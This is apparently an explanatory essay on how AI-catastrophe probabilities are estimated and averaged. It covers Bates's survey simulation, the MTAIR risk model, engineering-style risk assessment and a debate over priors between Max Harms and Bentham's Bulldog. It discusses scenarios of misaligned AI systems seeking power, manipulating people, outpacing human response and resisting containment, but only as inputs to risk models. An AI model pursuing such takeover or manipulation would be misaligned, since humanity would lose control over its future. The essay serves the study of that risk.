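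The simulation follows a method that Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord used in 2018 to study why we see no signs of aliens. It picks a random respondent's answer to the first question, then a random answer to the second, probably from someone else, and so on for all six. It multiplies the six answers, records the product, and starts again. After 5,000 rounds, just over half of the products were below 3%, and about 5% were 50% or higher.

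There are two common ways to average such numbers. The arithmetic mean adds the probabilities and divides by how many there are. The geometric mean of odds converts each probability to odds, multiplies the odds, takes a root (the square root for two numbers, the cube root for three) and converts the result back to a probability. *Average probabilities, not log odds*, a post that favours the arithmetic mean, gives the example of two experts who assign a claim probabilities of 10% and 1%. The arithmetic mean is 5.5%, and the geometric mean of odds is 3.2%.

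Bates's essay and replies to readers contain six estimates from the same survey:

| Calculation | Average used | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Average the answers to each question, then multiply the six averages | Geometric mean of odds | 18.7% |
| Mix answers from different people, then average the 5,000 products | Geometric mean of odds | 1.6% |
| The same 5,000 products | Arithmetic mean | 9.65% |
| Multiply each person's own six answers, then average the products | Geometric mean of odds | 2.3% |
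| The same personal products | Arithmetic mean | 17.3% |
| Ask people directly for the overall risk | Geometric mean of odds | 23.2% |

Bates says the risk drops from 18.7% to 1.6% when uncertainty is taken seriously, because high and low draws don't cancel out. Four premises at 60% and a fifth at 10% multiply to 1.3%, and even a sixth at 100% can't raise the product. This explains well why a typical product is low, but it doesn't show that the overall probability is low. The drop to 1.6% comes from the choice of averages. When a reader asked for the arithmetic mean of each question's answers, the six means multiplied to 9.74%, almost the same as the simulation's mean of 9.65%. They had to be close, because the mean of a product of independent quantities equals the product of their means. The simulation shows how widely the risk might vary, but it isn't needed to find the mean.

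Bates also thought the respondents were fairly consistent, because the 18.7% is close to the 23.2% they gave when asked directly. But the 18.7% comes from multiplying group averages. Multiplying each person's own probabilities first, and then taking the same kind of average, gives only 2.3%, a tenth of the direct answer. Some of the superforecasters who assessed Carlsmith's premises had the same problem.

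### Six premises at 10% or 90%

A simpler case shows what the simulation does. Suppose each of six premises is equally likely to have a probability of 10% or 90%. If they vary independently, there are 64 equally likely combinations. The most common combinations have three premises at 90% and three at 10%, which gives a product of 0.07%, also the median. The mean is 1.6%, more than twenty times higher, because a few combinations have much larger products. The combination with all six premises at 90% has a product of 53% and accounts for more than half of the mean.

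Now suppose the probabilities of the six premises rise and fall together, perhaps because they all depend on how competent the world's institutions are. Then either all six are 90% or all six are 10%.

| | Premises vary independently | Premises rise and fall together |
|---|---|---|
| Possible products | Seven values from 0.0001% to 53% | 0.0001% or 53%, equally likely |
| Mean | 1.6% | 27% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.07% | 0.1% |

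Each premise has an average probability of 50% in both columns, but the correlation makes the mean 17 times higher. A forecaster who uses single credences can also reach 27% by giving the later premises higher credences, assuming the earlier ones have come true. Replacing single credences with ranges doesn't correct a failure to update between steps, and using independent ranges builds that failure into the model.

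The geometric mean hardly changes because it averages on a logarithmic scale, where multiplying the premises' probabilities becomes adding their logarithms. The average of that sum is about the same whether the high values occur together or separately. Someone who looked only at the geometric mean could therefore miss a correlation that raises the probability of catastrophe from 1.6% to 27%.

The same thing happened in Bates's survey. Keeping each person's answers together instead of mixing them raises the geometric mean only from 1.6% to 2.3%, but it raises the arithmetic mean from 9.65% to 17.3%. Bates found few strong correlations between questions and thought the remaining ones did not undermine the general result. But a few people gave most of the lowest answers. By Bates's count, ten people gave at least one answer below 10%, and five of them gave 14 of the 19 such answers. Mixing spreads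 these answers across more respondents, so at least 37% of the simulated respondents have one, compared with 24% of the real ones. This is partly why the simulation contains so many low-risk worlds.

Mixing different people's answers may remove mistakes. If someone's answers are all low only because they are optimistic by temperament, there is less reason to keep those answers together. But if they are low because that person expects AI to be easy to control, the correlation reflects something that could be true of the world, and the simulation should keep it.

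Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, finds a similar dependence among Cappelen and colleagues' four survival stories, which leave a 6.25% risk if each has a 50% chance of working once the earlier ones fail. But people may need to use AI to oversee other AI, which works only if they can align it. Grossi supposes that half of the chance of successful oversight depends on alignment in this way. Oversight then has only a 25% chance of working after alignment has failed, and the risk rises to 9.4%. (Grossi calls this an increase of roughly 33%, but it is 50%.)

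Bates acknowledges that the method is "incredibly brittle to correlated parameters" and says the results "only hold under quite specific structural assumptions". For example, the method assumes that catastrophe requires every step on the list, and that there is only one AGI, so containing it ends the danger. Merging the list into four steps made very low products rarer but left the geometric mean about the same. The structure could also overstate the risk. Grossi notes that one unknown layer of protection with a 50% chance of working would halve it.

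### Why a bet uses the arithmetic mean

Readers of the essay argued at length about which average should be the headline figure. One described a game in which you toss a fair coin and then a second coin, and win if both land heads. The second coin is equally likely to have a 98% or a 2% chance of landing heads, so your chance of winning is either 49% or 1%. The arithmetic mean of these is 25%, and the geometric mean of odds is 9%.

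Suppose someone offers you $80 if you win, and you pay $20 if you lose. Over many games, with a new second coin chosen each time, you would win a quarter of them and gain an average of $5 per game. If you believed the 9%, you would expect to lose $11 per game and would refuse a good bet. The arithmetic mean is correct because the probability of an outcome is its probability in each possible world, weighted by how likely that world is:

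P(catastrophe) = P(world 1) × P(catastrophe | world 1) + P(world 2) × P(catastrophe | world 2) + …

If the 5,000 products represent worlds we might live in, the overall probability can't be 1.6%. About 5% of those worlds have a risk of at least 50%, and they alone contribute at least 2.5 percentage points.

The comparison with aliens obscures the fact that averaging the possible probabilities of catastrophe gives the overall probability. Suppose a coin toss decided whether the universe contains ten billion alien civilisations or none. The average is five billion, but there is a 50% chance that there are none, so an average number of civilisations can be a poor guide to whether any exist. If a coin toss instead decides whether the risk of catastrophe is 3% or 33%, the probability of catastrophe is the average, 18%.

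The geometric mean of odds is better used to combine several people's considered forecasts of the same event. Its defenders cite two large comparisons using past forecasts, where it did better than the arithmetic mean and the median. They also point out that one alarmist can dominate an arithmetic mean. If one forecaster in ten says 90%, the mean can't fall below 9%, however confident the other nine are that the event won't happen.

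But a single very low number can dominate the geometric mean. Suppose one surveyor says your holiday flat has a 50% chance of collapsing tonight, and another says the chance is one in ten trillion. The geometric mean of the odds is about one in three million, but it would still be unwise to sleep there unless you have a strong reason to distrust the first surveyor. An answer of 0% would make the geometric mean zero, so Bates changed every 0% to 1% and every 100% to 99%. When Bates dropped the highest and lowest tenth of the answers to each question, the headline estimate rose from 1.6% to about 7%.

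Bates defended the geometric mean using a reader's example of two people whose answers multiply to 0.0001% and 94%. The arithmetic mean is 47%, and the geometric mean of odds is 0.4%. Bates preferred 0.4% because the arithmetic mean treats the first person's answer as about 1%, which is thousands of times too high. But if each person is equally likely to be right, the overall probability is about 47% whether the lower answer is 0.0001% or 1%. The difference between those two answers therefore matters very little for deciding how to bet, although it matters a great deal for judging the first person's accuracy.

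Even if we accept the geometric mean for combining people's opinions, it doesn't support the 1.6%, because the 5,000 products mix different people's answers and probably almost none of them is anyone's opinion. The geometric mean of the opinions people actually gave is 2.3% if we multiply each person's own answers together, or 23.2% if we use their direct answers.

### What a low-risk majority can tell a decision-maker

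Bates cared more about the spread of the results than about any average, and explained why with an example about a house. An estate agent tells you the house has a 10% chance of catching fire each year. A builder then says the chance is 50% if an electrician called Smith did the wiring and 1% otherwise. For both to be right, there must be about an 18% chance that Smith did the wiring. The house is probably safe, but a fair price for a year's insurance is still based on the 10% chance.

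The builder's information helps you decide what to find out. Suppose a fire would cost $100,000, and rewiring the house for $20,000 would reduce the risk to 1%. At a 10% risk, rewiring isn't worth the money over a single year. But an inspection that showed whether Smith did the wiring would be worth up to about $5,300, because the result could change what you do, as in Good's theorem.

Bates similarly recommends spending more to find out whether the risk from AI is high or low, and especially whether people could contain a system that was trying to take power. Self-described experts differed most from the whole group on this question. They gave AGI a 76% chance of going on to disempower almost everyone, compared with 57% for all respondents.

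The recommendation is sensible, but the survey can't show that most possible worlds are low-risk in the way that most houses were wired by someone other than Smith. Another reader imagined two respondents who both give humanity a 50% chance of survival. One thinks survival depends on a future coin toss. The other thinks alignment is equally likely to be very easy, with a 99% chance of survival, or very hard, with a 1% chance. Research now could change only the second person's estimate, by showing whether alignment is easy or hard. Since both would write 50% on Bates's form, the simulation treats them identically. The spread in its results comes from disagreement between people, and Bates did not ask how much each person's estimate might change with more research.

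### A wide range with an alarming mean

Giving a wide range can also make a risk look larger than the person estimating it believes. In a thought experiment about a "humble cosmologist", a journalist asks for the probability that our universe is a simulation whose operators will shut it down. The cosmologist has no idea, but reluctantly gives a 1% chance that the probability is between 10^-100 and 10^-99, a 1% chance that it is between 10^-99 and 10^-98, and so on up to a 1% chance that it is between 10% and 100%. The median is 10^-50, but the journalist calculates the mean and reports that a renowned cosmologist gives shutdown a 1 in 230 chance.

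The journalist's arithmetic is right. About nine-tenths of the mean comes from the interval between 10% and 100%. By giving that interval a 1% chance, the cosmologist made a substantial claim while trying to express complete ignorance. The lower limit was also arbitrary. If the range had started at 10^-1000, with the same weight on every power of ten, the mean would have been about 1 in 2,300. Nobody has evidence that could distinguish a risk of 10^-100 from one of 10^-1000, but choosing one or the other as the lower limit changes the mean tenfold.

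The cosmologist could reasonably reject the 1 in 230 figure by withdrawing the range, but not by keeping the range and quoting its median. The same applies to anyone who gives a range for a premise about AI. They need a reason for the weight they put on the highest values, because those values can account for most of the final probability even when they seem unlikely.

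## One model that holds several arguments together

Bates's simulation covers a single list of steps. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk*, a 2023 paper from the Modelling Transformative AI Risk (MTAIR) project, describes a computer model that can also include arguments that aren't lists of steps, such as the comparison between AI and a new species. The model is probably the fullest published attempt to weigh arguments about AI catastrophe together, though users must do much of the weighing themselves.

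The MTAIR team say that tallying the arguments for a position doesn't work, because their underlying assumptions almost always overlap. They add that different arguments often use conceptual frameworks that don't fit together, a problem that discounting for overlap would not solve. By some counts, researchers hold as many as five partly overlapping worldviews, each concerned with different threats. One person may imagine an AI system taking over within days, while another imagines people slowly and legally handing power to AI systems. It is hard to say how much the second person's argument adds to the first's, because the two disagree about which events matter.

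### From sliders to a probability

The model is an influence diagram, a chart in which boxes stand for variables and arrows show which variables affect which. Users can run it in a web browser and change its inputs.

| Part of the model | What the user enters | What the model does |
|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith's six premises | A probability for each, assuming the earlier ones are true | Multiplies them, showing the running product |
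| Expert reviewers | A choice of reviewers, or a weight for each | Shows their results side by side, or combines them using the weights |
| Uncertainty | How widely the probabilities might vary | Draws many values for each premise and multiplies them |
| Arguments outside the premises | The credence in catastrophe that these arguments support by themselves | Combines it with the result from the premises, using another weight |

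The team call Carlsmith's list an inside view, because it breaks the catastrophe into causal steps. An outside view compares AI with a class of similar cases. The model refers to five such comparisons: new species that displace older ones, past predictions of human extinction, claims that one's own century is the most important in history, the track record of futurists, and the track record of predictions about transformative technologies.

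The diagram includes these five comparisons as a reminder of what to consider before choosing a number, but the calculation doesn't use them directly. Some of them overlap, since a failed prediction about a technology is also a failure of futurism. The model doesn't detect when a user counts the same failure under both headings.

The outside view has a fixed weight of 1. Suppose a user gives Carlsmith's premises a weight of 3, and the premises imply a 5% risk while the outside view suggests 1%. If the model takes a simple weighted average, the result is 4%, compared with 3% under equal weights. As in cluster thinking, averaging underuses any separate evidence behind the two numbers. The team call their approach to the outside view simplistic and doubt that anyone can merge the two kinds of argument deeply.

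### What happens when the inputs become less certain

If the user enters Carlsmith's own credences with no uncertainty, the model gives a 5% probability of catastrophe. The user can then widen the range around all six credences by the same amount in log-odds. At the widest setting the team plotted, the median result falls to about 0.75%, but the mean barely changes.

The median falls to less than a sixth of its original value without any new evidence that AI is safer. The team call this apparent fall in risk an illusion and recommend using the mean for decisions, which supports the readers who objected to Bates's headline figure. The mean also falls slightly, but only because the model keeps each premise's median fixed as the premise's range widens. If the model kept each premise's mean fixed instead, the final mean would not change.

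The illusion can also make catastrophe look more likely. If the model listed six problems that people must solve to survive, wider ranges would lower the median chance of survival. Rewording Carlsmith's premises as negatives would not have this effect because, as Soares objected, it leaves the argument unchanged.

The mean stays steady only because the model treats the six ranges as independent. The team give the general rule for two uncertain probabilities, x and y:

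mean of (x × y) = mean of x × mean of y + covariance of x and y

Covariance measures how much two quantities rise and fall together. The mean rose when Bates kept each person's answers together because those answers tended to rise and fall together. The team say the real covariances are probably not zero, but the model cannot represent them.

This omission seems to affect how the model describes expert opinion. The team report a median of 9.15% among Carlsmith's reviewers. When the model instead fits a curve to the reviewers' answers on each premise and draws from the six curves separately, the resulting distribution has a median below 1%, and only 5% of it lies above 27%. Yet two of the twelve reviewers, Soares and Kokotajlo, gave credences that multiply to more than 27%. Twelve people are too few for a precise comparison, and a few of them did not accept Carlsmith's division into premises.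 Still, drawing the premises separately would produce this kind of error, because it splits up the answers of reviewers who were pessimistic about every premise.

### Counting a shared cause once

A model can represent connections between arguments if it includes the causes of those connections as variables. A Bayesian network does this by giving each variable a probability for every combination of values its direct causes can take. When someone learns that one variable is true, the network updates the probabilities of the others.

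Suppose rivalry between AI developers is equally likely to be intense or mild. The chance of catastrophe is 20% if it is intense and 5% if it is mild, so the starting probability is 12.5%. People then observe signs of intense rivalry, such as companies shortening their safety tests or hiding accidents. Each sign is four times as likely under intense rivalry as under mild, and the signs affect the chance of catastrophe only through what they reveal about rivalry.

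| Signs observed | Probability of catastrophe in the network | Probability from tallying the signs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| One | 17% | 17% |
| Two | 19.1% | 22.7% |
| Ten | 20% | 84% |

The tally multiplies the odds of catastrophe by about 1.43 for every sign. After ten signs its estimate reaches 84%, although nobody in the example thinks the risk could be above 20%. The network avoids this because the signs can only make people more certain that rivalry is intense. Once they are nearly certain, further signs barely raise the estimate.

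The MTAIR model contains no shared cause of this kind, so it doesn't have this advantage yet. It does make disagreements easier to locate, because two people with different answers can copy each other's inputs one at a time and see which ones matter. The team compare this with a dispute over what to do with old oil platforms off Santa Barbara. They say that a model turned the discussion to specific assumptions and options, and that 20 of the 22 organisations involved then agreed on a plan. This is encouraging evidence that a model can help people negotiate, but people can agree on a plan without agreeing on every probability. It also doesn't show that a model can estimate a risk with no precedent.

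### Objections to the variables

A workshop with fellows of PIBBSS, an AI safety research programme, exposed problems with the variables taken from Carlsmith. Participants thought it unnatural to include a trillion dollars of damage as a stage in some takeovers. An AI system might gain power legally as people delegated more to it, or quietly through manipulation and economic pressure, without a visible disaster. They also asked whether money spent on defence should count towards the trillion.

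The premise about alignment difficulty caused a different problem, because it covers several situations. Alignment could be hard overall even if careful developers had already built safe systems that help defend against dangerous ones. Anyone estimating the chance of a trillion-dollar failure therefore has to average over very different worlds. The table below uses invented numbers for four worlds the participants described.

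| World in which alignment is hard | Probability of this world | Chance of a trillion-dollar failure | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe systems already help with defence | 30% | 20% | 6% |
| Earlier accidents led to a strong response | 30% | 30% | 9% |
| One system gains power too fast for anyone to respond | 10% | 95% | 9.5% |
| All systems are misaligned, but events move slowly | 30% | 80% | 24% |
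| Total | 100% | | 48.5% |

The user enters only the total but needs eight numbers to calculate it. The user must then update the mixture before judging the next premise. Given a trillion-dollar failure, the probability of the fast takeover rises from 10% to about 20%, and the probability of the world with safe defenders falls from 30% to about 12%.

Several participants suggested splitting the alignment premise into one question about whether people will build misaligned systems and another about how hard it is to build aligned ones. They also wanted the model to include whether developers would detect misalignment before release. Others proposed replacing "advanced capabilities" with measurable skills such as hacking or spreading propaganda. The order in which systems gain abilities could matter too. A system that understands its situation but plans badly might try clumsy manipulation that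 people notice, giving them a useful warning. But a system with a dangerous skill and little understanding of the world might still design and release a biological weapon.

Most existing forecasts concern AGI rather than Carlsmith's APS systems, so they don't solve the problem of choosing inputs. Under some definitions, a system could count as AGI because it matches people on many short tasks, even if it lacks the long-term planning that an APS system needs. Someone who enters an AGI forecast may therefore be giving a probability for a different kind of system.

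The model also leaves out some catastrophes. The participants mentioned rapid technological or social changes that get out of control without any AI system seeking power. They thought Carlsmith's structure was biased towards optimism, but they did not want to replace it with a model equally biased towards pessimism, in which survival requires everything to go right. They also recommended giving the outside view as much weight as the premises, which is more than its default weight.

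Readers of the article disagreed about whether the MTAIR model was the "actual mathematical model" of AI catastrophe that the economist Tyler Cowen had asked for. One thought that Cowen would want a model of how AI companies, regulators and thieves respond to incentives, and that economists don't regard survey results as a model. A defender replied that nobody calculates the chance of a war over Taiwan from equations, and that expert judgement and war games are better tools for political questions. The MTAIR model works out what follows if the experts' probabilities are correct, but the critic is right that it doesn't explain why a misaligned system would cause a disaster.

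### Numbers that nobody can check

Adding the missing connections would require many more estimates. Multiplying Carlsmith's premises takes six probabilities, but a full description of how six yes-or-no variables relate takes 63. A network needs fewer if some variables don't affect each other directly. Even so, a variable with three yes-or-no causes needs eight probabilities, and one with ten causes needs 1,024.

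Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) describe the same difficulty in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, which draws on a workshop with 22 experts. Five inputs form ten pairs that might be related, and ten inputs form 45. They say that most current models assume the inputs are independent and that this is rarely justified. For example, an AI system that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at helping it avoid detection. But estimating these connections adds new numbers, which may be too uncertain to be worth including.

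The estimates are also hard to check. Researchers can't compare a model of AI catastrophe with past cases, as insurers do with floods, because there are none. *Extinction Risks from AI* (2024) adds that even getting indirect evidence typically requires building powerful AI, which increases the risk if there is one. Researchers can test some individual links in a model. For example, Jackson and colleagues suggest trials that measure how much an AI system helps novice hackers. The results could show whether one of the model's estimates is reasonable, but they would provide little evidence about what would happen after a successful attack.

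Using several models could make an assessment less dependent on one list of variables. The MTAIR team planned to treat different detailed models as competing experts, but included only Carlsmith's. Participants in the 2026 workshop also favoured using several models. They noted that two models may give different estimates of a risk's size and still rank the precautions in the same order, which may be enough to choose a precaution.

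Combining the models into one probability is harder. Weather forecasters give more weight to models that have predicted well, but models of AI catastrophe have no such record. Suppose one model gives Carlsmith's 5% and another gives Soares's 77%. Putting 10% of the weight on the second gives 12%, and putting 50% on it gives 41%. The choice of weight can matter more than the detail inside either model. Agreement between models is reassuring only to the extent that they rely on different assumptions and experts.

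### Later work on risk models

Some researchers have since tried to adapt methods from engineering. In probabilistic risk assessment, engineers trace the sequences of failures that could lead to an accident and estimate how likely each sequence is. At a nuclear power plant, they can do this by combining the known failure rates of pumps, valves and other parts. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) explains why the method works badly for modern AI systems. These systems don't divide neatly into parts with known failure rates, developers keep changing them, and they may fail in ways that nobody had listed.

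Their version starts with a structured list of a system's capabilities, its knowledge of dangerous subjects and its means of acting. Assessors trace possible routes from these features to harm in society, and also work backwards from the harms. They record their evidence and assumptions, then place the likelihood and severity of each risk in broad bands, such as powers of ten. A workbook combines the results into a report card. The MTAIR model can leave out risks that don't fit a familiar story, and this method makes such risks harder to overlook.

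The bands avoid the false precision of exact probabilities, but they become very wide when an assessor combines them. If three successive steps each have a probability between 1% and 10%, the probability of all three lies between one in a million and one in a thousand. The report card also covers a particular AI system, so it doesn't directly measure how likely AI in general is to cause a catastrophe.

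Jackson and colleagues compare two newer proposals, each co-written by some of the group. One models selected scenarios, such as a type of cyberattack, by estimating how often people attempt it, how likely each step is to succeed and how much damage follows. It then estimates how much AI changes each number. The other uses a Bayesian network to assess whether a threat has crossed a limit that calls for action. Bayesian networks handle dependencies better, but a standard one can't represent loops, such as attackers and defenders repeatedly adapting to each other.

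A model of selected scenarios omits the risk from all others, so the workshop participants thought many current methods may give only lower bounds on the total risk. That is right if the estimates for the included scenarios are accurate. If those estimates are too high, the total could also be too high, even with many scenarios missing.

In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) show how to calculate the risk without assuming independence, though they don't estimate it. They distinguish three permanent outcomes: extinction, the collapse of civilisation, and humanity's loss of influence over its future. They warn against simply multiplying the chances of avoiding each outcome after a catastrophe, because the outcomes, like routes to disaster, may overlap and share causes.

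Their rule for the total avoids this problem:

P(permanent outcome) = P(catastrophe) × P(permanent outcome | catastrophe) + P(permanent outcome without catastrophe)

The last term includes a gradual loss of human influence with no sudden disaster. Carlsmith's product counts such a loss only if it involves a trillion dollars of damage. The rule holds however closely the events are related, as does Carlsmith's product of conditional credences.

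Sienicki and Sienicki also explain why looking at that second probability alone can mislead. Suppose there is a 10% chance of catastrophe, made up of an 8% chance of one from which humanity would recover and a 2% chance of a permanent one. A new safeguard reduces these to 2% and 1.5%. The chance that a catastrophe would be permanent, if one happens, rises from 20% to 43%, even though the overall risk of a permanent catastrophe has fallen.

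## The same arguments with different starting probabilities

A model that handles every overlap correctly still needs a prior, and two people who enter different priors can get very different probabilities from the same evidence. Priors were disputed in the debate over *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. *IABIED Book Review* quotes in full the book's claim that if anyone builds a superintelligence using anything like current techniques and understanding, everyone on Earth will die.

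A philosophy blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog reviewed the book. He thinks the danger is serious but puts the chance that misaligned AI will kill or disempower everyone at 2.6%. Max Harms, an alignment researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, replied with *Bentham’s Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*, which criticises both how the blogger reached his number and his view that Yudkowsky and Soares are overconfident.

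### Five ways to avoid disaster

Bentham's Bulldog lists five things that could prevent a catastrophe. He estimates each one on the supposition that the earlier ones have failed.

| What would prevent catastrophe | Chance that it does | Chance that catastrophe is still possible |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody ever builds superintelligent agents | 10% | 90% |
| Ordinary training makes the systems safe enough | 70% | 27% |
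| Researchers find better alignment methods in time | 70% | 8.1% |
| A near miss leads people to shut the systems down | 60% | 3.2% |
| A superintelligence turns out to be unable to defeat humanity | 20% | 2.6% |

He knows about the multiple stage fallacy and says he avoids it by making each estimate conditional. Harms agrees that reasoning in stages can be sound, but thinks you can tell yourself to suppose the earlier stages have failed without really doing so.

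His best example is the third stage. One reason Bentham's Bulldog gives for expecting researchers to solve alignment is that they can shape a system's drives through reinforcement learning, which rewards some behaviours and penalises others, and can train it in many different environments. But anyone estimating the third stage has already assumed that this kind of training failed. Harms would merge the two alignment stages into one with a 91% chance of success. The product stays at 2.6%, but the merged stage is easier to judge. Someone who gives alignment only an 80% chance of working, in time and in every system that matters, gets 5.8%.

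Harms also thinks 60% is far too high for the shutdown. An AI system would have to do something frightening, and people would have to notice, unite against it, win, and then ban the technology more or less permanently. Bentham's Bulldog had himself pointed out that five steps with an 80% chance each all happen only a third of the time. Using a third instead of 60% raises Bentham's Bulldog's final figure to 4.4%. But Harms gets that third by giving every step the same middling probability, which is one of the habits he criticises. An attack that killed thousands of people would make several of the steps much more likely at once.

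According to Harms, a ban after a near miss is also no objection to the book, because Yudkowsky and Soares only say what happens if somebody builds a superintelligence. He would use two stages: whether people build one, and whether things go well if they do. If every shutdown comes before anyone has built a superintelligence, the blogger's estimate of the chance that nobody builds one rises from 10% to 15%, and his estimate of the chance of catastrophe if somebody does is 3.0%. The rearrangement barely changes the blogger's view of the book's claim. He is optimistic mainly because he expects alignment to work, and he and Harms would still disagree about that.

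The list also leaves out some catastrophes. Bentham's Bulldog estimates about another 8% chance that AI will cause extinction or permanent disempowerment in other ways, such as through deliberate misuse. If the two estimates don't overlap, his total is between 10% and 11%, four times the estimate that most of the argument was about.

### Who is overconfident?

Bentham's Bulldog called Yudkowsky and Soares overconfident. Harms made the same criticism of Bentham's Bulldog, arguing that a 2.6% chance of catastrophe means a 97.4% chance of avoiding it, which is more confident than the typical expert.

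One commenter thought they were using the word "confident" in different senses. If someone gave an obscure blogger a 55% chance of winning the 2028 US presidential election, people would call this wildly overconfident, even though 55% is close to even. In this sense, people are confident if their estimate is far from a reasonable prior, whether or not it is near 0% or 100%.

The likelihood ratio someone needs to reach their conclusion measures how far they have moved from their starting probability. Harms guesses that Yudkowsky would give about a 99% chance of catastrophe if people built a superintelligence without an alignment breakthrough, though Yudkowsky declines to give a number. The table compares that guess with the blogger's 2.6%, treating the two slightly different events as the same.

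| Prior | Evidence needed to reach 2.6% | Evidence needed to reach 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 13:1 for catastrophe | 49,000:1 for |
| 5% | 2:1 against | 1,900:1 for |
| 50% | 37:1 against | 99:1 for |
| 80% | 150:1 against | 25:1 for |

With a prior of 80%, Bentham's Bulldog needs much stronger evidence than Yudkowsky does to justify his final probability. The two need equally strong evidence at a prior of about 62%, and below that Yudkowsky needs stronger evidence, so their final probabilities alone aren't enough to tell which of them is overconfident.

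### From 80% and 0.2% to 99% and 5%

In the comments, Harms gave an example in which Yudkowsky has a prior of 80% and Bentham's Bulldog has one of 0.2%. After seeing the same evidence, they could reasonably end at 99% and 5%. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 25:1 would produce both results. It would raise Yudkowsky's odds from 4:1 to 100:1, or 99%, and Bentham's Bulldog's odds from 1:499 to 25:499, or just under 5%.

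The shared evidence has widened the gap between their probabilities from 80 to 94 percentage points. The ratio between their odds hasn't changed, and one person's odds are still about 2,000 times the other's. Harms concludes that people who disagree should compare their evidence and what it implies, and stop criticising each other for having the wrong final number.

More evidence would eventually bring the two estimates together. A second, conditionally independent piece of evidence with a likelihood ratio of 25:1 would raise the lower estimate from 5% to 56%, and a third would raise it to 97%. Restating the first piece would leave the estimate at 5%. Priors matter so much in arguments about AI because independent evidence is scarce.

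Harms invented the two priors, and it isn't obvious that differences this large come from priors. One commenter imagined a person who claims a 62% chance of being murdered in the next year. Most people would object by citing the murder rate, even if they knew nothing about the person's experiences. Harms replied that this objection works only because sane people share roughly the same prior about murder, so a claim of 62% implies surprising evidence.

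The commenter then supposed that the person has had two best friends, one of whom was murdered, and therefore uses a prior of 50%. The person calls this a prior, but it is a mistake about how much evidence one friend's murder gives about their own risk. The commenter suspects that gaps as wide as the one between 99% and 5% usually involve mistakes or disagreements of this kind, which people can discuss.

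The commenter seems right about this dispute. Harms himself attributes the authors' pessimism to their many years of looking for solutions and failing to find any. That experience is evidence, so it belongs in the likelihood ratio. If it brought Yudkowsky to 80%, then he and Bentham's Bulldog haven't seen the same evidence. It would then be more useful to ask Yudkowsky to describe those years than to accept that the two have different priors.

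### When arguments are unconvincing

Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* calls the book's thesis an extraordinary claim that requires extraordinary evidence. A claim is extraordinary in this sense if its prior probability is low. Someone who starts at 0.1% needs evidence that favors the claim by about 1,000:1 to reach 50%, while someone who starts at 10% needs only 9:1.

Harms objects to treating a lack of proof as an argument against the risk. He imagines someone before telescopes who makes a wild claim about the planets and supports it with a convoluted argument. A listener who gave the claim a 1% chance hears the argument, finds it worthless and stays at about 1%. According to Harms, the listener should explain their disbelief by saying "my prior is low", because a failed argument is no reason to think the claim false.

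A worthless argument has a likelihood ratio of 1:1, so a listener who starts at 1% stays at 1%. A listener who started at 50% would have stayed at 50%, so the argument's failure can't explain why the first listener is at 1%. The low prior can't fully explain it either, because an argument with a likelihood ratio of 1,000:1 would have moved the same listener from 1% to 91%. People who call the case for AI risk unconvincing are usually reporting both a low prior and weak evidence, and it would help if they gave a rough number for each.

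Missing evidence counts against a claim if the claim made that evidence likely. One of Harms's critics argued that a leading expert's book should contain the best arguments, so a reader who finds none of them convincing has learned something. Suppose such a book would persuade this reader 60% of the time if the risk were as high as the authors say, and 30% if it were not. The reader would then remain unpersuaded 40% of the time if the authors were right and 70% if they were not, and this 40:70 ratio lowers a credence of 10% to 6%. If the book would persuade the reader 95% of the time when the authors were right, the ratio would be 5:70 and the credence would drop below 1%.

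So it matters how much evidence readers should have expected from this book. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, write that the book's title would lead one to expect plenty. Harms says that Yudkowsky and Soares deliberately kept it short and introductory, and that a non-expert who finishes it as pessimistic as they are has made a mistake. If they intended that, a reader's failure to reach 99% is almost no evidence against their view. Another commenter thought they should have explained this in the introduction, and should at least have summarised what made them so sure.

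Harms accepts that well-behaved AI systems would be evidence against a theory that implied every system as capable as today's would be obviously sociopathic. But he wouldn't expect current systems to think about world takeover even if their successors will be dangerous, because training wouldn't have rewarded such thoughts. Bentham's Bulldog would expect dangerous training methods to have produced such thoughts by now, so he finds their absence more reassuring than Harms does.

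The same rule applies to the pessimists' failed search for a way to align AI. The commenter who wanted a summary thought that Yudkowsky must have other reasons for his certainty besides seeing every proposal fail, since many researchers know of no working proposal and are much less certain. Suppose there is a 50% chance that alignment is solvable in time, and that if it is, researchers had a 50% chance of finding a promising approach by now. Their failure to find one lowers the chance that alignment is solvable in time from 50% to 33%. To lower it to 1%, their chance of finding an approach by now would have to have been 99%, which is hard to believe of a young field studying systems that don't exist yet.

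### Reference classes

A prior can come from how often similar events have happened. A set of similar events is called a reference class, and a new invention or threat belongs to many such classes. In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, Zach Freitas-Groff collected dozens of estimates in six broad classes. Five of these classes bear on human extinction, and the table gives his figures for fifty years.

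| Reference class | Lowest to highest estimate | Weighted arithmetic mean | Weighted geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Species that faced a much more intelligent or newly invasive species | 0 to 67% | 6.7% | 0.5% |
| Other alleged extinction threats, such as asteroids and bioweapons | 0 to 0.06% | 0.005% | 0.0004% |
| Earlier inventions that seemed threatening | 0.6% to 6.3% | 3.9% | 2.8% |
| Serious incidents with existing AI systems | 0 to 0.1% | 0.07% | 0.14% |
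| Serious defects in products such as cars and medicines | almost 0 to 58.5% | 2.3% | 0.06% |

The sixth class compares AI with governments and corporations, which control far more resources than most individuals. Freitas-Groff uses this class only to estimate how much of the world's resources AI might take over.

He gives the most weight to the comparison with species, then to other extinction threats, and he reduces the weight of estimates that largely repeat one another. His combined prior for extinction is about 4% using the arithmetic mean and 0.03% using the geometric mean. Different ways of interpreting and combining the reference classes give probabilities of extinction by 2070 from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6. Suppose the arguments about AI then have a likelihood ratio of 25:1.

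| Prior | Posterior after evidence of 25:1 |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.25% |
| 0.03% | 0.7% |
| 4% | 51% |
| 1 in 6 | 83% |

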